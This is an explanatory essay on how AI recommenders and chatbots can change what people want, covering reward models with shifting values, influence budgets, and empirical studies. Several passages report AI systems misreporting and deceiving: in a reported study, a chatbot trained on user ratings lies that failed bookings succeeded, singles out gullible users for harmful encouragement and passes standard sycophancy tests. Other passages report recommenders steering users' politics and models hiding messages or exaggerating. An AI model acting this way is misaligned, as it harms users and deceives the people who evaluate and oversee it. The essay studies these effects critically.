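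In the second game, the agent sees a number and sends a signal to another player, who bets on what the number is. The agent can earn points only through that bet. When its objective ignored the signal's effect on the bet, every signal scored the same, so the agent learned nothing and the other player had to guess. The researchers got better results by letting the agent influence the other player and checking each new policy for deception before adopting it. That agent learned to report the number honestly. But the check tried every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

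A designer could also respond to Byrnes by marking less of the world as delicate. The AI doctor could earn credit when the patient correctly answers questions about the risks of each option, while his choice between them remains delicate. This would give it a reason to spend the hour explaining, but no reason to favour either option. Byrnes points out that beliefs and desires are entangled, and a patient who understands the figures will probably choose the check-ups. But the AI's score would be the same if he understood them and still chose the operation. Deciding who writes the questions is a harder problem, because questions only about the dangers of surgery could push him towards the check-ups much as a slanted message would.

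## When influence changes what people want

The AI doctor's patient wanted to stay alive whichever treatment he chose, so his risk of death was a fair measure of each way of informing him. There is no such measure when the influence changes what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learned in training that people end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health, so it soothes hers and supports her in eating badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a diet that might have horrified her at the start. We can't judge the assistant by her preferences until somebody decides which preferences count, because the assistant's actions determine which ones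 she ends up with.

### A model in which values can change

Engineers usually write a planning problem as a Markov decision process, which combines a world model (the probability of each next state after each action) with a reward for each step. The reward function stays the same throughout. A dynamic reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. It differs from the ordinary kind in two places:

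P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world, and

R_θ(s, a, s′), so each cognitive state has its own reward function.

This kind of reward function also scores steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober woman can have firm views about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk.

The main example in the paper is about a user called Bob. Each day, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist the next day, or leaves him alone, which returns him to his original values.

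| Daily reward | Shown conspiracy theories | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| by Bob's original values | −100 | 10 |
| by his values as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

With his original values, Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even on days when he would enjoy them. As a conspiracy theorist, he always wants to see them, even on days when he would hate them. The two sets of values call for opposite policies, so Carroll, Foote and colleagues would call Bob's problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by every set of values the person could come to have.

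A programmer could include Bob's cognitive state in the world state and write a single reward function that depends on it. But she would still have to decide which of his values to use to score each day. The obvious choice, though it has consequences, is to score each day by the values Bob holds that day.

### Scoring each day by that day's values

Recommender systems trained for long-term engagement roughly judge each day by the user's tastes on that day, because those are the tastes his clicks reflect. For Bob, the first day of influence counts as −100 because he still has his original values. Every later day counts as 100 because his values have changed by then.

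| Days the planner looks ahead | Total if it always influences Bob | Total if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 30 | 2,800 | 300 |

A planner that looks at least three days ahead therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A month of this is worth −3,000 by his original values.

The conclusion that Bob is better off requires the −100 he would report on Monday to be on the same scale as the 100 he would report on Tuesday with different values. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. Bob could also easily distort the numbers. If he knew how the planner added them up, he could report −10,000 for the first day to protect himself. As a conspiracy theorist, he could then raise his own figures in response, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop.

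### Planning further ahead, or less far

A designer might try to prevent some influence by shortening the planner's horizon, since Bob is safe from a planner that looks only two days ahead. A system trained on single replies can't learn a plan that takes fifty messages, and a short horizon may end before later rewards can make up for a loss like the first day's −100. Carroll, Foote and colleagues proved a result about longer horizons for a person who has two possible sets of values and can't change back after switching. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a planner that scores each moment by the person's values at that moment will cause the change, provided its horizon is long enough.

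Short horizons encourage other kinds of influence, because the agent ignores harms that come later. For example, a recommender that counts only immediate clicks will show clickbait, even though it leaves users disillusioned later. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The effects can also combine. In one of the paper's examples, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing him gives a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A real recommender can influence people in many ways at once, each with its own pattern of rewards over time, so a company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait could make it worthwhile for the system to get users addicted.

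### Locking in the values someone starts with

A designer could instead learn Bob's values once, at the start, and score every later day by them. If Bob starts with his original values, the planner leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer asks, the planner shows him conspiracy theories every day. If he lost interest one morning, it would show him more of them to win him back, although he no longer wanted to see any. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he will be reporting values that the system has kept in place. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a frozen model of its user, which carries the same risk if the model is never updated.

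A planner that scores outcomes by a person's initial values may still change those values. Suppose a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks the two he originally wanted, and his score by his original values rises from −1 to 0. By his new values, his score is −5, because he is worried and still missing his target.

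Assistants that keep learning can slow people down too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled people whose assistants pull them towards a running average of their own past values. Meanwhile, the values that suit their society drift at a speed v. If we leave out the influence of other people, each user ends up behind by

v(α + λ) / (λw),

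where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its record of the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from her surroundings. With the researchers' standard settings (α and λ both 0.1, w = 0.05), she lags by 40v. Without the assistant's pull she would lag by 20v, and with an assistant that updated five times as fast, by 24v.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that assistants influence a user less while her values are far from those her circumstances call for. In a simulation, those values are specified in the program, but a real assistant would have to judge them for itself. If society were becoming crueller, a user whose values lagged behind might be the better person. The researchers accept that resisting social change can be morally necessary, but their measure of success doesn't account for this.

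### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose values should count. In one test case, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would dislike it, and each further step would score −10 by his new values. The table gives the best policy under each answer when Derek starts with his original values.

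| Notion | What it rewards | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | each step, by the person's values at that step | influenced | left alone |
| Final reward | every step, by their values at the end | influenced | influenced |
| Initial reward | every step, by their values at the start | left alone | influenced |
| Natural shifts reward | each step, by the values they would have had then without the AI | left alone | influenced |
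| Constrained real-time reward | the same as real-time reward, but only for policies that don't alter how their values develop | left alone | left alone |
| Myopic reward | the next step only, by their current values | left alone | influenced |
| Privileged reward | every step, by one set of values the designer considers correct | depends on the set | depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | policies that every set of values they could have rates at least as highly as inaction | left alone | left alone |

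Final reward has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight. But it leaves out any objections Bob had beforehand, so the planner can gain by influencing him even if it looks only one step ahead. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this, since people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

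Natural shifts reward avoids locking people into their earlier preferences, and it is close to a path-specific objective whose baseline is a default policy. It gives the AI no credit for helping someone develop better values than they would have developed alone. It also leads the AI to push Derek towards poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI. Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI from influencing people's values, which leaves it unable to do anything in most of the paper's examples.

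Myopic reward makes the AI less capable and still permits clickbait. It can also be hard to tell whether a trained system is short-sighted, as Krueger and colleagues' cooperating agents showed. Privileged reward works well if the designer has chosen the right values, but people disagree about which values are right. Even when the values are right, pursuing them can lead a planner to change them, as with Derek's ambition.

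The paper introduces ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), which allows influence only if the result is at least as good as having no AI by every set of values the person could have. Among the policies that qualify, it picks one that can't be made better by one set of values without becoming worse by another. For Bob, the only policy that qualifies is inaction. ParetoUD can also approve influence that looks harmful. It lets the assistant frighten the man about dehydration, because drinking two units is better by every set of values he could have. Each set of values counts the same amount of anxiety under every policy, so the anxiety never counts against frightening him.

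Another example suggests that no formula of this sort will be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once energised she will be glad of the nudges and want more. The rewards are the same as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but stop the recommender from influencing Bob. A rule based only on the rewards and probabilities has to treat both cases alike.

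### Whose preferences have authority

Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapted Derek's story from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares two theories of what a person has most reason to do. According to the self-interest theory, she should do what is best for her over her whole life, giving equal weight to her past, present and future desires. According to the present-aim theory, her reasons depend on what she wants when she acts, so a reason can disappear when her aims change.

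Parfit argued that the self-interest theory is an unstable compromise. The theory allows me to ignore other people's desires because they aren't mine. But when I decide what to do, I ask what I should do now, and "now" picks out a time just as "I" picks out a person. A defender of the theory therefore has to explain why I may ignore desires that aren't mine but not desires that aren't mine now. They could argue that reasons must hold at all times, but the same arguments may show that reasons must hold for all people, which would support impartial concern for everyone instead of self-interest.

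If Parfit is right, we can't assume that all of Bob's days should count equally. A planner that followed the present-aim theory on his behalf would leave him alone, because that is what he wants today. But if somebody else made him a conspiracy theorist overnight, the planner would serve his new desires just as readily. One version of the theory counts only desires that aren't irrational, which might exclude some of the new ones. Parfit was also writing about people deciding for themselves. Derek has to forecast whether he will still want to write poems in ten years, while an assistant that can change his desires is partly choosing whether he will.

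The philosopher L. A. Paul studies changes that people can't properly assess in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such experiences teach people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and also change their core preferences. Falling in love for the first time can do both. Paul (2014) imagines a single chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and family have already become vampires, and they say it is amazing. Only they know what it is like, but they are judging it with vampires' preferences. Bob's recommendation of conspiracy theories would likewise reflect his changed preferences.

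This is a problem for lawyers and policymakers who evaluate an intervention by whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. Alice's assistant would pass the test if we asked her at the end but might fail if we asked her at the start.

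Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. Suppose Bob's original values get weight w and the values he would have as a conspiracy theorist get 1 − w. Influencing him then scores 100 − 200w a day and leaving him alone scores 110w − 100, so the planner leaves him alone only if w is above 20/31, or about 0.65. With equal weights, it would influence him. A designer could reasonably give no weight to a self that will exist only if the planner creates it, but that rule would also exclude the values of the energised Diana and of most people whom a good education produces.

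### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose limits on how far and how fast. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences we expect a person to have with the system and those we would expect under a baseline policy. The designer sets an influence budget B and a cap δ, and the system may use only policies that satisfy

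Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t.

Suppose an AI tutor raises a student's interest in mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 10, by 0.3 points a week more than the baseline would. If the cap on this gap is 1 point, the tutor exceeds it in the fourth week, when the gap reaches 1.2. A tutor that raised her interest by one point overnight and then stopped would stay within the cap. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast her interest changes, but as written it limits how far her interest moves from the baseline. To limit the rate, they would need to cap how much the gap changes from one week to the next.

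Lasting changes also use up more of the budget than temporary ones. A gap of 1 that never closes uses up a budget of 10 in ten weeks, while a gap of 1 that closes after a week uses only 1. Chatbots' effects do vary in how long they last. The shift in values in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) had receded by the next task, while the one in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) persisted for 14 days. Penalizing lasting changes more is sensible if the worry is permanent harm, but it also means that the more durable a tutor's good influence is, the sooner the tutor has to stop.

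Another gap in the rule is that it compares expected preferences. A system that pushed someone to one political extreme or the other at random could leave their expected preferences unchanged, and so would count as having no influence under the rule.

Kanwal and Tran add four more constraints, one of which distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. It forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate where their preferences depend on those beliefs. Showing Bob false theories would break this rule, but nudging Diana to exercise wouldn't. The rule can separate the two cases because it depends on whether the theories are true, which the rewards don't capture. It covers only factual mistakes, so it wouldn't stop a system from changing someone's values by other means. Another constraint requires that people endorse the outcome by the values they have at the end, and Bob would readily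 endorse it.

### Teaching and therapy

People go to teachers and therapists partly to change, so a rule that treats all change as damage fails in those cases. Suppose a student who hates mathematics gets an AI tutor. If the designer scores the tutor by the student's initial values, it does best by teaching her as little mathematics as possible. Under natural shifts reward, the tutor gets no credit for any interest it awakens. ParetoUD allows the lessons only if the student, while she still hates mathematics, would judge them no worse than having no tutor. Real-time reward and final reward let the tutor change her, but they would reward it just as much for making her love something easier to supply, such as quizzes with cartoon prizes.

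Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor. This is an improvement, because it permits roughly as much change as we already accept from teachers. But distance from the baseline doesn't account for direction, so the AI tutor uses up the same budget whether the student ends up a point more or a point less keen than she would have been with a human tutor. If the human tutor would have put her off the subject, the limits also restrict how much better the AI may do.

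Therapy shows the problem with using no intervention as the baseline. Someone who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought may continue to do so if nobody intervenes, and a chatbot trained on his initial preferences may encourage those patterns. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this baseline is inadequate for problems such as addiction, where preserving a person's agency may require changing what he wants. A human therapist would be the natural alternative baseline, though therapists differ a good deal in what they try to change.

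Many clients ask for help changing what they want. An addict, for example, may want to stop wanting the drug. The dynamic reward model can represent this only indirectly, by giving a high reward to actions that happen to change him. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that people could instead rate changes in their own values directly. Such ratings would distinguish the addict, who asks for the change, from Bob, who objects to it in advance. They wouldn't settle what to do for the student who hates mathematics, since she never asked to like it, or for Alice, who asked her assistant to ignore her later requests and then asked it to ignore that instruction.

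Another way to judge a change is by how it came about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, gives criteria for when a conversation has distorted someone's values. A change doesn't count as distortion if the user reflected on the chatbot's view, took it in thoughtfully and feels that the resulting values are their own, or if their values shifted because the chatbot corrected a factual mistake. By these criteria, a good tutor can change a student a great deal without distorting the student's values. Bob would say that his new values feel like his own, so whether they were distorted depends on whether he reflected and whether what he read was true.

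Users can also defend themselves. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, and finds that adjusting this behaviour over time can work better than following a fixed policy. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, treats the user as the leader in a Stackelberg game and the algorithm as the follower. Suppose a user spends 20 minutes on tempting content whenever she opens it and 10 minutes on content she values more. An algorithm that maximises her time will recommend the valuable content only if she refuses the tempting content more than half the time. She gives up some enjoyment now by refusing, so it is worthwhile only if she plans far enough ahead. Users who don't plan that far ahead end up serving the algorithm's goal instead.

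Shirali found that a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an additional click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead users have to plan. One of the paper's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. A client could steer it by leaving whenever it only reassures him, but someone who wants help controlling his impulses will find that especially hard.

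## Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots

A therapy chatbot that keeps clients talking by validating their feelings may have learned to do so from human conversations, or it may have learned that validated clients stay longer. It is steering clients only if it validates them to make them stay. To find out whether a real system steers people, researchers need evidence that its output changes what people think or do, that this change raises its score, and that training has taught it to use this effect to raise its score.

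In a simulation, researchers can watch a system learn, but they also write the rules for how its users react. Field experiments on social media feeds measure how real people react, but outside researchers usually can't rerun the algorithm's training to see what it learned and why. Language models are easier to study because researchers can train them and read all their output, though much of this work also relies on simulated users.

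### Recommenders that learn on simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender that shows a user thirty political articles, one after another, and earns a point for each click. Each simulated user is defined by three probabilities, which are the chances of clicking on an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The recommender observes only the user's clicks, so it has to infer the user's politics from them.

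After training by Q-learning, the recommender showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of a session, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on those. For the rest of the session it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

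Showing right-wing articles to the strong left user increases total clicks because of a rule that the researchers wrote into the simulation. Each article from the opposing side multiplies a partisan user's chance of clicking on his own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Suppose the factor is 1.05. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks (0.4 − 0.1), but it raises his chance of clicking on every later left-wing article by 0.02. This produces a net gain if more than fifteen left-wing articles are still to come, so the recommender shows the right-wing articles early. If opposing articles had no effect on him, showing them would only lose clicks.

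Kasirzadeh and Evans call this kind of steering user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits it if the same training would have led to different recommendations in a world where articles couldn't change users' preferences. The simulation includes a rough version of this test, because nothing the recommender shows the centrist user changes his preferences. The recommender followed the tastes he started with.

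The polarising strategy gained the recommender very little. The researchers also tried a crude alternative that picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever has done best, and it earned similar rewards. They find it worrying that repeated training kept leading to the polarising strategy even though a mostly harmless one did about as well. But the result also suggests that a company could give up such a strategy without losing much. The researchers chose a simple form of Q-learning that is certain to find the best strategy eventually, however small its advantage. The deep-learning versions that large platforms use have no such guarantee, so they might not find a strategy with so small an advantage.

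In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues also gave the recommender an incentive to change users' tastes. Tastes are represented as directions on a circle, and all users start near the same point. In two regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, so a recommender that moves them there gets more engagement. Users' tastes also drift towards those they expect the available content to satisfy. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this set-up so that a recommender trained for long-term engagement would act on its incentive to manipulate users.

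They scored each recommender by users' tastes at the time, by the tastes users started with, and by the tastes users would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

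The long-term recommender looks best to a company that measures only engagement (the first column of scores), but its recommendations had no value when judged by the tastes users started with. The penalised recommender's high total is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained it to maximise the sum of these same three scores. Its engagement was also 30% lower than the long-term recommender's, which most companies would consider a large loss.

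A real platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also tested a model that estimates them from 10,000 simulated browsing histories. When they trained an unpenalised recommender on this model, its true total was 3.36, but the model's estimate was 7.17. That estimate was still well below the one for the penalised version. A company using this method could therefore have identified the safer recommender, but would have underestimated how bad the other one was.

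Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site also had its effect on users' tastes built in. These simulations, all from 2023 or earlier, all show that ordinary training methods can find and exploit influence over users when doing so increases the system's reward, but they don't establish whether influencing real people would increase it.

### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, which were published in 2023. Users with chronological feeds saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

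This null result applies to people who had already been using the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues studied what happens when people start using it. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment tested the effects of switching the algorithm both on and off.

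Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one had 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 27% more posts from political activists, but 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

Among the roughly 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions about policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. For instance, 25% of those switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

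A change in whom people followed may explain the difference. Of the people newly exposed to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts that the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of the comparison group. Posts from these accounts would keep appearing after a switch to a chronological feed. The researchers calculated that the chronological feeds of people who had tried the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. If Facebook's algorithm had likewise influenced whom people followed before 2020, switching it off later would not have undone that effect. This explanation would also fit earlier experiments in which people stopped using Facebook entirely, and so no longer saw posts there from the accounts they followed. Leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in the 2018 experiment. In 2020 it seemed to reduce support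 for Trump, but that result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Another possible explanation is that people who make the effort to choose the chronological feed may react differently to new content. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. They also relied mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on their assigned feed, and about 85% said they had. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

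### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on the X feeds of 1,256 Democrats and Republicans before the 2024 US election. The participants' feeds all included some political content. A browser extension sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down the feeds of one group and adding more of them to the feeds of another. Each group had its own control group.

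| | What people saw | Attitudes and feelings | Behaviour on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 91% fewer hostile posts | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party; less anger and sadness while reading | No significant change |
| Hostile posts added | 23% more hostile posts | 2.5 points cooler towards the other party; more anger and sadness while reading | No significant change |

The warmth scale runs from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years' growth in hostility between American parties, a large change for one week. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the group that saw fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and the researchers didn't test whether the change in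 warmth lasted. *Science* published the study in 2025. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reports the published effects as about two points in each direction.

Most participants didn't notice that the extension had affected their feeds, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This also means people can't easily defend themselves against this kind of influence by watching for it.

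### Why an effect doesn't reveal an aim

In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the researchers, not X's algorithm, picked the posts for their likely effect on people's feelings. The experiment shows that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. Any algorithm that orders a feed could have this effect by accident.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm, but their results fit several explanations. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed, so the algorithm may simply favour popular posts. If conservative activists write popular posts, some readers' move to the right would be a side effect that did not help the algorithm meet its objective.

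Somebody at the company could also have designed the algorithm to favour one side. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. But an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content after the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. If an owner did tilt the feed on purpose, that would reflect the owner's aim and wouldn't be evidence that an algorithm trained on people's clicks learns to steer them.

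The behavioural results are more informative about that, because an algorithm trained on engagement can gain from changing people's opinions only if the change affects their engagement. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people's feelings about the other party changed, but their time on X, reposts and likes didn't change significantly. Hostile posts didn't attract more engagement than milder political posts. Political posts as a whole attracted more engagement than other posts, so an algorithm that ranks by engagement probably spreads hostile posts as a side effect of favouring politics.

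These null results don't rule out an incentive to make people more hostile. The repost rate was 1.07% among people who saw extra hostile posts and 0.52% in their control group. That is a large difference, but the study had too few participants to tell whether it was real. A week may also be too short for a change of attitude to affect how much someone uses a platform.

The field results also cast doubt on the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation that opposing articles polarise users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Christopher Bail and others on how people react to opposing views. Piccardi and colleagues report that field experiments meant to reduce polarisation, for example by showing people more content from the other party, have reduced it in some cases and increased it in others. A real recommender that copied the simulated one's strategy would lose clicks from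 every user whom opposing articles failed to polarise.

### Chatbots that learn to please

By 2023, studies by Perez and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues had found that language models tend to tell users what they already believe, which is called sycophancy. The studies provided some evidence that the usual training on human ratings contributes to sycophancy, although models may also learn it from the text they are first trained on. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers to factual and coding questions are right. Because their study included human raters, it is unusually good evidence that training on people's responses teaches systems to mislead people.

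Paid raters and users differ in an important way. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. The training repeated a simple cycle:

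1. The chatbot talks to many simulated users.
2. The users mark especially good and especially bad conversations.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot to make conversations like the good ones more likely and those like the bad ones less likely.

Within a few cycles, the chatbot was behaving badly in all four situations tested. It encouraged people tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and it agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When a ticket-booking tool failed, the chatbot told users, who couldn't see the failure, that the booking had gone through. When people asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks.

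In real life, many people would give a bad rating to a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on people seeking therapy, this time with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background details, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the details didn't include that these users were gullible.

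Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded bad behaviour, the trained chatbot scored the same on these tests as the original.

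Some of this behaviour is steering and some isn't. A user tempted by drugs gives a thumbs-up as soon as he reads an encouraging reply. The chatbot gets its reward whether or not he takes them, so if he does, that is a side effect. With users who weren't sure whether to try something harmful, the chatbot's later ratings depended on what they did, so it could gain by steering their choice. After training, far more of these users went ahead. But the researchers had written a rule that users who went ahead had a good experience and might then rate the conversation more highly, a set-up they call unrealistic. Talking users out of a trip is steering too, because people who no longer want a ticket have no reason to complain about a failed booking.

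The researchers asked one chatbot to write down its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often planned to manipulate him for his own benefit. This could be evidence of an intention to manipulate, but the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produces its answer. Applying Ward and colleagues' test of intention would require guaranteeing the thumbs-up in advance and checking whether the chatbot still encouraged the user.

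Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harm when they trained chatbots over up to ten exchanges instead of one or two. Theoretical work, including Carroll, Foote and colleagues' result about long planning horizons, suggests that systems that plan further ahead have more opportunity to influence people. Williams and colleagues blame unstable training for the lack of an increase, so better methods might give a different result.

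### Tests of manipulation between models

Newer studies test finished models without training them on users' responses. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. In one, the model sells a product that may be defective to a scripted buyer who asks five factual questions. In another, it sorts a product manager's inbox, with a hidden instruction that messages on a certain topic count against its performance. The researchers varied whether the model's instructions forbade or allowed manipulation, how much it could gain, and how hard it would be to succeed honestly.

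The most manipulative models in one setting were often not the most manipulative in another. For example, the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling. Across the first five settings, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Each correlation is a rough estimate because there were only six models, but a good result in one test doesn't guarantee that a model is safe elsewhere.

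The conditions that led models to manipulate also varied by setting. Where models could gain by misrepresenting facts, as in sales, they did so mainly when it was hard to succeed honestly. Where they could gain by misrepresenting their plans or acting against someone's wishes, incentives and permission mattered more. The statistical evidence for this division is weak because there were so few settings. But Zaman and colleagues predicted in advance which group the inbox task would fall into, and the results for all six models matched the prediction.

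In the bargaining setting, each model states how much it values a shared resource and receives more if it exaggerates. Five of the six models exaggerated less often when the penalty was higher, as we would expect of an agent that lies because it benefits from lying. In the inbox task, Claude hardly ever hid messages, even when its instructions allowed manipulation, while four of the other five models often did.

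The instructions gave the models these incentives, so the tests measure how models respond to a reward described to them, not what they would learn from millions of users' reactions. The models also interacted with other models and scripted characters, which may be easier or harder to fool than people.

### Personalised advice to real investors

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) measured how a chatbot affects people's decisions. The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and then rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose ones that investors could reasonably rank in any order. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance.

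For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income, age and values. Independently of this, the chatbot adapted its style to personality for half of them. It gave everyone the same evidence in the same order.

When the chatbot tied its arguments to participants' lives, 59% of them changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the other participants. On a scale from 0 (agreement with the chatbot) to 4 (complete disagreement), the first group moved 1.48 points towards the chatbot's ranking, while the others moved 0.98. Both groups had started about 2.65 points away on average. Matching the chatbot's style to participants' personalities had no reliable effect on their decisions.

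Neither kind of personalisation in the study changed how likely people said they were to invest in the chatbot's favourite company, or how confident they were. Neither made people rate the chatbot as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. However, people who heard arguments about their own lives said the chatbot had influenced them more. Rahman and colleagues note that earlier research on personalised persuasion is mixed. Political messages written for a person's profile have often worked no better than general ones, and larger studies found that a model's training and its use of relevant evidence mattered more than personalisation.

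These results suggest that what a system learns depends on which user response its developer rewards. Training a chatbot on users' ratings would not have encouraged this kind of personalisation, because people didn't rate it any higher. But a financial company that trained its chatbot on how often customers took its advice would have rewarded the personalisation, and customer satisfaction surveys wouldn't have revealed the change.

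The researchers told this chatbot what to argue for, so the experiment can't show that a system would learn to do it by itself. The participants also had no money at stake. Nobody ranked the companies twice without talking to a chatbot, so we don't know how many participants would have changed their rankings anyway.

### Support for human agency

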